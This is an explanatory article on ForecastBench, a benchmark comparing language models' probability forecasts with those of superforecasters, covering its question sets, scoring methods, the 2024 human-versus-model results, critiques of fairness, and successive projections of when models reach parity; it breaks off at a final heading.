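# ForecastBench and the projected date at which language models match superforecasters

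## How ForecastBench works and what the 2024 contest between people and models found

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that measures how accurately language models forecast future events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs it and releases a new set of yes-or-no questions every two weeks, on subjects such as conflict, prices, sport and public health. Entrants answer with probabilities, which FRI scores as the outcomes become known. The ranking also includes a sample of the general public and a panel of superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

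In July 2024, 39 superforecasters gave their answers over nine days and clearly beat every model. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since used the benchmark to project when models would catch up. In July 2026 it published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which still compared the models with the superforecasters' 2024 answers. Those answers therefore matter to every later claim of parity.

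Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) presented the design and first results of *ForecastBench* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their co-author Philip Tetlock made superforecasters known through his studies of forecasting tournaments. Earlier researchers had mostly tested models on past events that happened after the models' training data ended. For example, if a model's data stopped before the end of 2023, they could ask it whether a nuclear weapon would go off in 2023. Karger and colleagues distrusted this method because cut-off dates are estimates and later stages of training can add newer facts. Each new generation of models also makes the old questions useless, and developers have a financial interest in good results. Questions that nobody can answer yet avoid leaks because no training set can contain the answers, but researchers have to wait to score the forecasts, in some cases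 for ten years.

ForecastBench originally measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 by reporting 90%.

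### A round in July 2024

Each round draws on a question bank, which FRI's software updates every night at midnight UTC with new questions and data from nine sources. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorts the questions by subject and removes badly posed ones. Four of the sources are prediction markets or forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). They supply market questions, which already have a probability set by a crowd of users, and FRI favours those with a lot of active trading. One Metaculus question in the 2024 set was whether the Cavendish banana would fall below half of world banana exports in any year before 2035.

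The other five sources are regularly updated data series. ACLED counts protests and armed clashes, DBnomics and FRED collect economic and other public statistics, and the remaining two are Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. The software makes dataset questions from these sources by filling in a template. One question was whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts were due.

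Forecasters give one probability for each market question and eight for each dataset question, for dates 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead and three, five and ten years ahead. The eight forecasts can differ a lot in difficulty. For Abbeville, the seven-day forecast is a fair test, but the 180-day forecast is very easy because it compares a January day with a July day.

FRI makes the question set about ten days before forecasts are due and records a freeze value for each question then. For a market question, the freeze value is the crowd's forecast, such as the 48% for the banana question. For a dataset question, it is a relevant current figure, such as the 17.95 °C at Abbeville on 12 July. The experimenters could show a model the freeze value or withhold it, and this choice affected the results on market questions.

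The set for models had 1,000 questions, drawn from a bank that then held 6,435. Half of the bank came from ACLED, so about half the test would have been about conflict statistics if FRI had sampled at random. FRI instead aimed to spread the questions evenly over sources and, within each source, over subjects. According to the slides Karger and colleagues used to present the paper, the set had 250 market questions, 250 dataset questions, and 500 combination questions, each made by pairing two ordinary questions from the same source. For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. This tests whether a forecaster recognizes how events are related, for example that a stock-market record is strongly related to a recession but not to a Spanish World Cup win.

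The full set required about 11,250 probabilities, because each dataset question had eight dates and each pair of questions had four outcomes. Teams had 24 hours to produce them, and FRI made the set this large partly so that nobody could do it by hand. FRI gave the human forecasters 200 questions from the same set and left out the combinations, since superforecasters' time is expensive. People could start forecasting days before the deadline, once the set was made, while models had the same deadline but received their questions only on the last day.

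FRI then scores the forecasts every night. For dataset questions, it compares each forecast with the latest data once the forecast's target date arrives. Market questions can stay open for years, so FRI scores those forecasts against the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day until the question closes, then uses the true outcome. This is a reasonable stopgap because crowds tend toward the truth as a closing date nears, but it also inflates the scores of forecasts close to the crowd's. The overall score is the average of the dataset score and the market score, regardless of how many forecasts each includes.

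By October 2025, each round had shrunk to 500 questions, half market and half dataset, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, which listed no combination questions. FRI kept the ten-day lead and the 24-hour window when it opened the contest to outside teams, according to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds.

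### The two human surveys

For the public survey, FRI recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for finding research participants. FRI first gave a short introductory survey and disqualified people whose responses looked suspicious, for example because they had rushed. In the main survey, which took an hour and paid $10, each person answered 20 randomly chosen questions. Each question received at least 40 responses, and the average was 49. People had an average of three minutes per question to forecast and write a rationale, and dataset questions required them to consider several dates.

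The superforecasters worked under easier conditions. FRI engaged 39 of them for nine days, guaranteed each $1,000 plus bonuses for accuracy, and assigned each 20 questions to forecast alone. Roughly halfway through, a group stage began in which they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss each question, revise their forecasts, and take on questions beyond their own 20. Each question received at least 3 forecasts, and the average was 8. The assigned forecasts alone would have averaged only about 4 per question, so about half of the forecasts were on questions people took on beyond their assignments.

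FRI took the middle forecast on each question as the group's answer. On the leaderboard, "superforecaster median" has referred to this set of middle forecasts ever since.

The human forecasters also had freeze values. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of FRI's published data, Dominus (2026) found that all 90 market questions in the human set came with the market price, and that some superforecasters used it. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." On market questions, a panel of eight could therefore start from the view of everyone trading on the platform.

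### What the scores were

Karger and colleagues tested 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried each in several ways. With the simplest prompt, the model gave only a number. With a "scratchpad" prompt, it restated the question, listed reasons for no and for yes, made a first estimate, and then checked it for overconfidence. Some runs added news articles, some added the freeze value, and some added both. The published comparison with people covers forecasts up to 180 days ahead on the 200 shared questions, which came to 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts.

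| Forecaster | Dataset | Market | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters scored better than both the public and the best model, Claude, with a p-value below 0.001 in each case. The difference from Claude is significant even though the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters and 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude), because the test compares scores on each question. This cancels most of the variation that comes from some questions being harder for everyone. Claude scored better than the superforecasters on 31% of the questions.

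Those p-values assume that the questions are independent of one another. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate their confidence, though they think the variety of sources makes it unlikely to matter much. All the forecasts were also due on a single day, 21 July 2024, so one sharp move in share prices afterwards could settle many stock questions the same way. The superforecasters' lead is probably wide enough to hold despite this, but a single round is too little evidence for a figure as precise as "below 0.001".

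Claude and the public look tied overall, but Claude was better on dataset questions and the public was better on market questions. Showing Claude the crowd forecast cut its market score from 0.133 to 0.107 and left its dataset score unchanged, so the crowd forecast accounts for the whole gap between the last two rows of the table. News articles did not help. Claude scored 0.139 when it was given them without the crowd forecast.

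The market column is the less reliable of the two. It rests on 76 forecasts but carries half the weight. FRI also scored an artificial entrant that repeated the platforms' crowd forecast on the due date, and it got 0.073 on these questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.074. However, many of the questions were still open, and those were scored against the crowd forecast itself. Dominus looked again in August 2026, when 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had closed, and found 0.083 for the superforecasters against 0.100 for the market price. The superforecasters therefore seem to have known something the crowd did not, though the sample is rather small.

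Older figures also circulate from the preprint that Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title, *ForecastBench*. It gives scores of 0.093 for superforecasters, 0.107 for the public and 0.111 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with p-values around 0.01. The preprint covers only the 7-day and 30-day dates, and its results put the public slightly ahead of the superforecasters on market questions, 0.048 to 0.051. The superforecasters' lead over the best model grew from 0.018 in the preprint to 0.026 in the final version.

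The models did worse on combination questions. Nobody had asked the people these questions, so Karger and colleagues estimated their answers by multiplying their probabilities for the two events, as if the events were independent. This put the people at a disadvantage, since someone considering the pair would have allowed for any connection. With the combinations included, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130. The people's scores improved because these questions are easier to score well on: only one of the four outcomes can come true, and giving each a 25% chance already earns 0.19. But Claude's score worsened from 0.122 to 0.131. The models could also have multiplied two separate forecasts, and these results suggest they often did something less accurate.

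These results are for models from mid-2024. Bastani and colleagues reported that by October 2025 the public median had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. Karger and colleagues used the 2024 scores to estimate how much computing power, or how high a user rating on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, a model would need to match the superforecasters.

### Whether the human standard was fair

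Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, thinks FRI could have gotten better forecasts from them. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* complained that the forecasters faced a large volume of questions under "severe time constraints" and "did not work in teams". It said the company's own basic assignments put 16 or more superforecasters on a question, use structured methods to combine their views, assign colleagues to challenge the reasoning, and revise forecasts as news comes in. The company had no part in designing the study and has an obvious commercial interest in the result.

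The group stage took up about half of the nine days and let people do much of what a team does: read each other's reasons, argue and change their minds. The flat statement about teams is therefore wrong. By July 2026, in *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment had softened the wording to superforecasters "working largely alone, with minimal updating", which is more accurate. The discussion was optional, lasted a few days and involved whoever had taken the same question, whereas a standing team has practice in working together. Good Judgment points to randomised trials from the research project it grew out of, in which teams did better than individuals. Knowing how far the median moved between the individual and group stages would settle the point.

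The criticism that the superforecasters were rushed is partly right. Twenty questions in nine days would have been manageable, but they chose to do more. Eight forecasts on each of 200 questions meant about 41 questions per person, or between four and five a day, and each dataset question required thinking about eight dates. At that rate, nobody was going to spend an afternoon researching a single Metaculus question. Without the extra work, the panels would have been half the size.

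Small panels probably did more harm on dataset questions, which had no market price for forecasters to consult. Neither the people nor the models could revise their forecasts later, so the lack of revisions is a criticism of what ForecastBench tests and did not favor either side in the 2024 contest.

If Good Judgment is broadly right, the superforecasters won in 2024 despite performing below their best, which strengthens the result. But a model that later matches their median will have matched only a part-time panel of about eight, and a better-run panel might still outperform it.

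In October 2025, a commenter called aog raised an objection in the opposite direction under a forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), writing that it seemed "a bit unfair" to compare a single model with the median of a crowd. A crowd's median forecast usually beats most of its members' forecasts because individual errors cancel out. The commenter wanted to see one model compared with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

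The point is sound, and it applies even more strongly to the public, whose median combined forecasts from about 49 people per question. Claude's tie with that median suggests that it already forecast better than a typical member of the public in 2024. Karger and colleagues scored each group only by its median, so the table doesn't show how Claude compared with a typical superforecaster.

ForecastBench also tested ensembles of models. It gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three prompts written by superforecasters, then combined the nine resulting forecasts in three ways. On the full 1,000-question set, the best ensemble scored 0.155, worse than the 0.123 Claude scored alone when given the crowd forecast. The ensemble did well on market questions, at 0.068, but its 0.242 on dataset questions was barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Each of the three models alone scored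 between 0.186 and 0.211 on dataset questions with at least one of the same prompts. Such a large gap between the ensemble and some of the forecasts it combined suggests that something in the procedure went wrong, so the result is little guide to how well a good ensemble could have done.

The comparison favoured the models because their 0.122 is the best score from several dozen combinations of model and prompt, chosen after scoring, while the superforecasters had one entry. The superforecaster median is still hard for a single model to beat. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who called beating it "a much higher bar" than being competitive, and who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI".

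## How forecasters who answered different questions are compared

In July 2024 the models and the superforecasters answered the same 200 questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could compare their scores directly. FRI can't do this for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, because the model, as FRI acknowledged, answered none of the questions the superforecasters did. The same is true of every later model.

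A raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions a forecaster gets. Someone who knew the exact probability of every event would average about 0.03 on events with a 3% chance and 0.24 on events with a 40% chance. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributed 62% of the variation in performance to question difficulty. In a separate comparison of seven models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 85.2% to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, but the question's share is clearly much larger. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the luck of which questions a forecaster gets, but it doesn't correct for one round being harder than another.

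FRI's solution, introduced in October 2025, is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger set it out in a technical report, *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*. According to Murphy, the formula for each forecast is:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty of all questions

The last term is the same for every forecaster and only shifts the results back to the familiar scale, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25. FRI gets the difficulty figure differently for dataset questions and market questions.

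### Dataset questions

For dataset questions, FRI uses a two-way fixed-effects model, a standard method that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. FRI fits the model to all the scores at once. The question effect represents difficulty, which is high if forecasters did worse on the question than they usually do.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 in a 2024 round and an older model scored 0.14. In a 2025 round, the older model scored 0.20 and a newer one scored 0.17. The older model did 0.06 worse in 2025, which suggests that the 2025 questions were 0.06 harder. On the 2024 questions, the newer model would therefore have scored about 0.11, just behind the superforecasters, even though its raw score was far worse than theirs.

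This works only if the older model was equally good in both rounds. If outdated knowledge made its score 0.02 worse in the second, the 2025 questions were only 0.04 harder, and the newer model's adjusted score should be 0.13. Ageing models therefore make recent questions look harder than they are, which makes new entrants look better than they are. Dominus reports that, to limit this, FRI drops models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

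The rule also makes the chain of comparisons longer. No model that took part in July 2024 could stay in the estimate beyond July 2025, so comparing a 2026 system with the superforecasters involves at least two intermediate sets of models, and errors can enter at each step. Superforecasters surveyed about the benchmark made the same complaint, according to Good Judgment, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute warned that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove most of the problem.

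The model also assumes that each question is equally difficult for every forecaster. Since 2024 only AI systems have answered the questions, so the recent difficulty estimates reflect what is hard for AI systems, and people might struggle with different questions. Good Judgment adds that developers can now train their systems on the question templates and data sources, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. If developers have done so, their systems have really improved on these questions, but the adjustment will count that improvement as general forecasting skill.

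### Market questions

For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so no such chain is needed. Suppose the price was m and the outcome was o (1 or 0). Before FRI adds back the average difficulty, a forecaster who submitted exactly m scores (m − o)² − (m − o)² = 0 whatever the outcome, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

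Suppose forecaster A gives 90% to an event that the market prices at 95%, and forecaster B gives 55% to a different event that the market prices at 40%. Both events happen.

| | Forecast | Market price | Brier score | Difficulty | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |
| B | 55% | 40% | 0.2025 | 0.3600 | −0.1575 |

The adjustment ranks B above A, even though A has a much better raw score. A had an easy question and did slightly worse than the market, while B had a hard question and did much better than the market.

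B was also lucky that the event happened, and would otherwise have scored +0.1425. If the true chance was 55%, B's expected score was −0.0225, an advantage equal to the square of the 15-point gap between B's forecast and the price. It takes many questions to distinguish an advantage of that size from luck. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, because their forecasts can't change the amount FRI subtracts.

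When everyone answers the same questions, FRI subtracts the same total from each forecaster's score, so the ranking doesn't change. The forecasting company Vaticinus Research confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). The adjustment matters when FRI compares entrants from different rounds, as it does whenever it compares a recent system with the superforecasters.

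The due-date price FRI uses is about ten days newer than the freeze value that forecasters see. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0767 for the due-date price and 0.0843 for the freeze value. Copying the freeze value therefore scores about +0.008, slightly worse than zero. An entrant with web access can look up a newer price, and the leaderboard doesn't show who has done so.

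Here the market takes the place of the intermediate models, so the comparison is fair only if market prices were about as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If market prices have become more accurate, a 2026 system needs more skill than the superforecasters did to beat them by the same margin, and its adjusted score understates its skill.

Dominus found, using 423,396 resolved forecasts, that a forecaster's lead over the market differs between easy and hard questions. When the market's squared error goes up by 0.10, the average forecaster's goes up by only about 0.067, so forecasters who get many uncertain questions look better than they should. The effect is weaker among strong forecasters. It also makes almost no difference to the 2024 panel of superforecasters, whose 57 resolved questions were a fairly ordinary mix. Correcting for it would move their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. A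 new panel would need the same check.

FRI tested the whole method on simulated data, for which it knew the correct ranking. Dominus gives the results as rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The difficulty-adjusted score reached 0.91 and the plain Brier score 0.64. Of two established alternatives, the Peer Score, which compares each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question, reached 0.81, and a version of the Brier Skill Score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, reached 0.78. The adjustment is clearly better than leaving scores alone. However, a claim of parity depends on how well the method separates two forecasters near the top, and a correlation across the whole field is a weak measure of that.

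### The three leaderboards

The baseline leaderboard ranks models as released, with no tools, fine-tuning or market forecasts. FRI uses it to track progress in the models themselves. The tournament leaderboard is open to any method, including search and ensembles, and FRI gives entrants the market forecasts. Claims of parity with superforecasters refer to the tournament leaderboard.

The two boards also score market questions differently. Dominus found in FRI's code that the baseline board uses two-way fixed effects for market questions as well. FRI explained that the latest market price is a fair standard for tournament entrants because they have tools to look it up, which baseline models lack.

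FRI also told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. That would be a loss for anyone interested in the models' own forecasting ability, because a baseline model has to produce its own forecast on a market question, while a tournament entrant can score respectably by repeating the crowd's.

New systems wait 50 days before they join the tournament leaderboard. FRI chose this period after studying how quickly rankings settle. Rankings on market questions are fairly stable by then, though only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay in it. Entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions, and FRI assigns a forecast of 50% to any question left unanswered.

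The preliminary leaderboard gives earlier results by including a system once 225 of its dataset forecasts have resolved, which typically takes about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). It leaves out market questions. FRI considers the early rankings robust, but a narrow lead on this board is weak evidence that a model forecasts better than superforecasters, because the order can soon change. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, and three of them had fallen below by mid-April, as Good Judgment pointed out.

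The tournament leaderboard keeps the equal weighting of market and dataset questions, so by August 2026 each of the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions counted about nine times as much as one of their 521 resolved dataset forecasts. Equal weighting prevents dataset questions, which are easy to generate, from dominating the overall score, but it also allows a few surprising market outcomes to change the superforecasters' score noticeably.

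### The Brier Index

In March 2026 FRI changed the scale on its leaderboard. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argued that few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good, since its units are squared probabilities. Their Brier Index takes the square root and turns the scale round:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster scores 100 on the index for perfect foresight, 50 for always saying 50%, and 0 for being completely confident in the wrong answer every time. The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score of 0.086 converts to 70.6, and the best models' 0.103 converts to 67.9. A forecaster would also get 70.6 by giving 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. The index measures how close the probabilities were to the outcomes, not the share of questions a forecaster got right, so someone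 who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would favor the correct outcome every time but score only 51.

Kučinskas and colleagues at first wrote that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper, meaning that it always rewards honest forecasts. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that this was wrong, and FRI published a correction on 5 March. Taking a square root can remove this property. With a single question, the index depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58 by forecasting 70%, but 70 by forecasting 100%.

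The incentive to exaggerate fades quickly as the number of questions grows. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated that with only ten independent questions the best strategy is already very close to honesty, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds. Related questions count for less than independent ones, but there are enough of them that the mistake hardly matters in practice. Taking the square root doesn't affect the rankings either, because FRI does it after averaging the Brier scores. If FRI took the square root for each question separately, the order of forecasters could change.

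The overall index also differs from the average of the dataset and market indices. In the leaderboard of 20 April 2026 that Murphy reproduces, the superforecasters scored 63.9 on dataset questions, 80.3 on market questions and 70.9 overall, while the average of the first two is 72.1. The 95% confidence interval was 62.6 to 65.2 for their dataset index and 76.3 to 85.8 for their market index, which was then based on 56 questions.

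That market index had fallen to 75.6 by August, although the superforecasters had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty that FRI adds back to every adjusted score. The average rose by 36.9% in four months as the pool of resolved questions changed and market prices proved less accurate on it. The figures work out as follows:

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
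| Superforecasters' adjusted score, before adding back | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' score after adding back | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Brier Index for submitting the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

FRI adds the same amount to everyone's score, so the change doesn't affect the ranking on any given day, but it does mean that index values from different days can't be compared. For example, a system that scored 77 on market questions in August was ahead of the superforecasters, even though their April score was well above 77.

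The size of a lead also depends on the date. The superforecasters' margin over the due-date price shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3, although their adjusted score did not change. In April, Good Judgment compared the superforecasters' score of 80.3 with the nearest AI system's 75.8 and concluded that the system's error was about 50% larger. At August's average difficulty, the same difference in adjusted scores would have meant an error only about a third larger.

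Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted market score instead, because it doesn't change once a question has resolved. Dataset questions have no equally fixed score, because new forecasts can change the estimated difficulty of old questions. The superforecasters' overall adjusted Brier score, which combines both types of question, rose from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 by March 2026, again without any new forecasts from them.

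## Projections of the parity date, from 2024 to 2026

FRI first estimated how capable a model would have to be to match the superforecasters, and later estimated when that would happen. For the first estimate, Karger and colleagues compared the models' 2024 Brier scores with their Chatbot Arena ratings and with their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They fitted a straight line to each comparison (using the logarithm of compute) and extended it to the superforecasters' score.

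| Measure | Level needed to match superforecasters | 95% interval | Correlation with Brier score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1,406 | 1,346 to 1,633 | −0.68 (p = 0.003) | 0.47 |
| Training compute | 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations | 9.69 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸ | −0.67 (p = 0.046) | 0.41 |

R² is the share of the variation in Brier scores that a line explains, and both lines explain less than half. The compute estimate is especially uncertain. Its correlation and p-value together imply that it is based on only about nine of the 17 models, and the top of its interval is about 900 times the bottom.

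Converting the compute threshold into a date requires a growth rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. Its data also showed the training compute of the largest models growing 4.9-fold a year. At that pace, the largest models would have reached the threshold around May 2025, with an interval from early 2024 to mid-2028. Superforecasters still led every model on the leaderboard in October 2025, so the central estimate was probably somewhat too early.

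A smaller problem is that the Arena threshold of 1,406 doesn't match the published line, Brier score = 0.506 − 0.000298 × rating, which reaches the superforecasters' 0.096 at a rating of about 1,376. Rounding can't explain the 30-point difference, but the difference matters little because the interval is almost 300 points wide.

### The straight line of October 2025

Difficulty-adjusted scores put models from different years on one scale, which let the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) project a parity date directly. FRI fits a straight line to the scores of record-setting models over time and finds the date when the line reaches the superforecasters' score. In October 2025, FRI put the superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. It estimated that the record was improving by 0.016 a year and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025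 to January 2028.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131. The best model score improved by 0.030 in the 23 months between that release and GPT-4.5's in February 2025, or about 0.016 a year. At that rate, closing the remaining gap would take another 0.020 / 0.016 = 1.25 years, which gives a parity date of May 2026.

FRI's date is six months later because it comes from the fitted line, not from GPT-4.5's score alone. Working back from November 2026 at 0.016 a year puts the line at about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was roughly half a year ahead of the trend. Starting from the line is more cautious because the best of many models has usually had some luck with its questions, and much of GPT-4.5's market score came from copying the crowd forecasts it was given.

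The interval extends further after November 2026 than before it. An uncertain rate of progress would produce this asymmetry, because the time to parity is the gap between the line and the superforecasters divided by that rate. The gap was about 0.028 in February 2025. If the true rate were 0.020 a year instead of 0.016, parity would come about four months earlier, and if it were 0.012, seven months later.

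FRI also projected a date for each type of question:

| Questions | Leading model | Improvement per year | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | o3 | 0.020 | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 |
| Market | GPT-4.5 | 0.015 | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 |
| Overall | GPT-4.5 | 0.016 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |

The overall date is puzzling because the overall score is the average of the other two. If all three lines had been based on the same models, the overall line would have crossed between March and June 2026, since by June the models would have matched or passed superforecasters on both types of question.

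FRI did not explain this, but different models probably held the records for the two question types. Suppose model A scores 0.13 on dataset questions and 0.07 on market questions, while model B scores 0.15 and 0.05. Each model averages 0.10, but the best dataset score and the best market score average 0.09. The overall line can therefore lag behind the separate lines, because it tracks the best average from a single model, while each separate line tracks the best model for that question type.

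The market projection is the weakest of the three. Its interval began in March 2025, seven months before FRI published it, because the method doesn't exclude dates that have already passed. Superforecasters still led on market questions in October. The improvement of 0.015 a year is also a poor measure of forecasting skill, because a model that copies the crowd has little room to improve. On the baseline leaderboard, where models don't see the crowd forecast, market scores were improving by 0.036 a year.

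### How the date moved

FRI revised the overall date twice in the next five months, and in March 2026 it gave one date for each scale.

| Projection | Scale | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Brier score | October 2026 | – |
| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
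| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The projected date moved back to March 2027 even though the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems had narrowed from 0.020 to 0.017 in the scores that Kučinskas and colleagues reported. The two leading systems were an ensemble from the company Cassi AI and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20. The researchers dated the Grok preview to October 2025, eight months after GPT-4.5. At the projected rate of 0.016 a year, the gap should have shrunk by about 0.011 in that time, but it shrank by only 0.003. This slower progress is probably the main reason for the delay.

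The change of scale alone accounts for the other two months, from March to May 2027. The Brier Index uses a square root, so the same improvement in the Brier score adds more to the index when the score is already good. Going from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point, while going from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6. Steady progress on the Brier score therefore looks like accelerating progress on the index, which a straight line fitted to the index cannot capture.

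For example, suppose the record improves from 0.131 to 0.103 in two years and the target is 0.086. On the Brier score, progress is 0.014 a year and the remaining gap is 0.017, so parity is 14.6 months away. On the index, the record improves from 63.8 to 67.9 and the target is 70.7. Progress is about 2.05 points a year and the gap is about 2.77 points, so parity is 16.2 months away. Kučinskas and colleagues called the shift a modelling artifact and said they had no strong evidence that progress was closer to a straight line on one scale than on the other.

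They also warned that they had fitted the lines to a small number of models over about two years. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the fitted line, but not the chance that progress will speed up or slow down. The trend cannot stay linear forever, because at 0.016 a year the score would reach a perfect zero about five years after parity, and nobody can foresee every event. FRI had said in October that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close.

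Metaculus contests show how badly a short trend can mislead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) scores a team of AI forecasting bots against a team of professional forecasters, where zero means equally good and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, −17.7 and −20.03 in the first two of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026, and −0.26 that summer. A straight line through the first four scores would have wrongly predicted that the bots would keep falling further behind. The questions changed each season, which accounts for some of the movement.

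### What forecasters and experts expected

Predictions based on people's judgment differed by much more than FRI's successive projections did. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025), recorded in July 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked the election forecaster Nate Silver about a prediction from the year before. Silver had said that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters, and he thought this was still about right. Cowen had said two to three years in 2024 and now said one to two, and he pointed out that this was the same prediction for the date.

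Silver argued mainly that forecasting, unlike a mathematics problem, deals with a system whose inputs keep changing. He pointed out that language models were very bad at poker, where players have to adapt quickly to one another. He also doubted that a model could learn good judgment by imitating people who have it. He thought that copying the taste of his partner, an artist, would get him to a B+ understanding of art at best, and he said that a B+ trader is often on the losing side in a market.

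Cowen thought Silver overrated the human standard. He said superforecasters are disciplined people with good methods, "not Einsteins". He guessed that five of them could write a five-page prompt that would bring GPT-5, which was about to be released, up to their level.

FRI said in October 2025 that its data favoured Cowen, and the July 2026 parity report came at the very start of his range. Silver's range begins in 2034, so he was far too pessimistic if ForecastBench is the test. But he had added that the answer depends on how competitive the exercise is, and the two had not agreed on a test. Cowen was less right about how it would happen, since the system at the top of the leaderboard in July 2026 did much more than use a long prompt, searching for current information and combining several models.

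FRI also asked a larger group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. In results from February 2026, which Good Judgment quotes, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. FRI described the superforecasters as the "most bullish" group.

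Good Judgment objected to that description because many who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. Some respondents said that the benchmark had many data-heavy questions, which suit AI. One noted that FRI tests many systems every two weeks and that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of getting ahead by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. But the systems answer many of the same questions, so their luck is correlated and the real chance is lower.

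Good Judgment is right that an early date does not necessarily reflect well on AI. But these objections are reasons to expect AI to reach parity early, so they do not support a later date. The superforecasters' median date is also earlier than their record might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most, and AI experts less. On ForecastBench, however, the superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts, possibly because they know from experience what such questions demand.

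### How the projections compare with the July 2026 result

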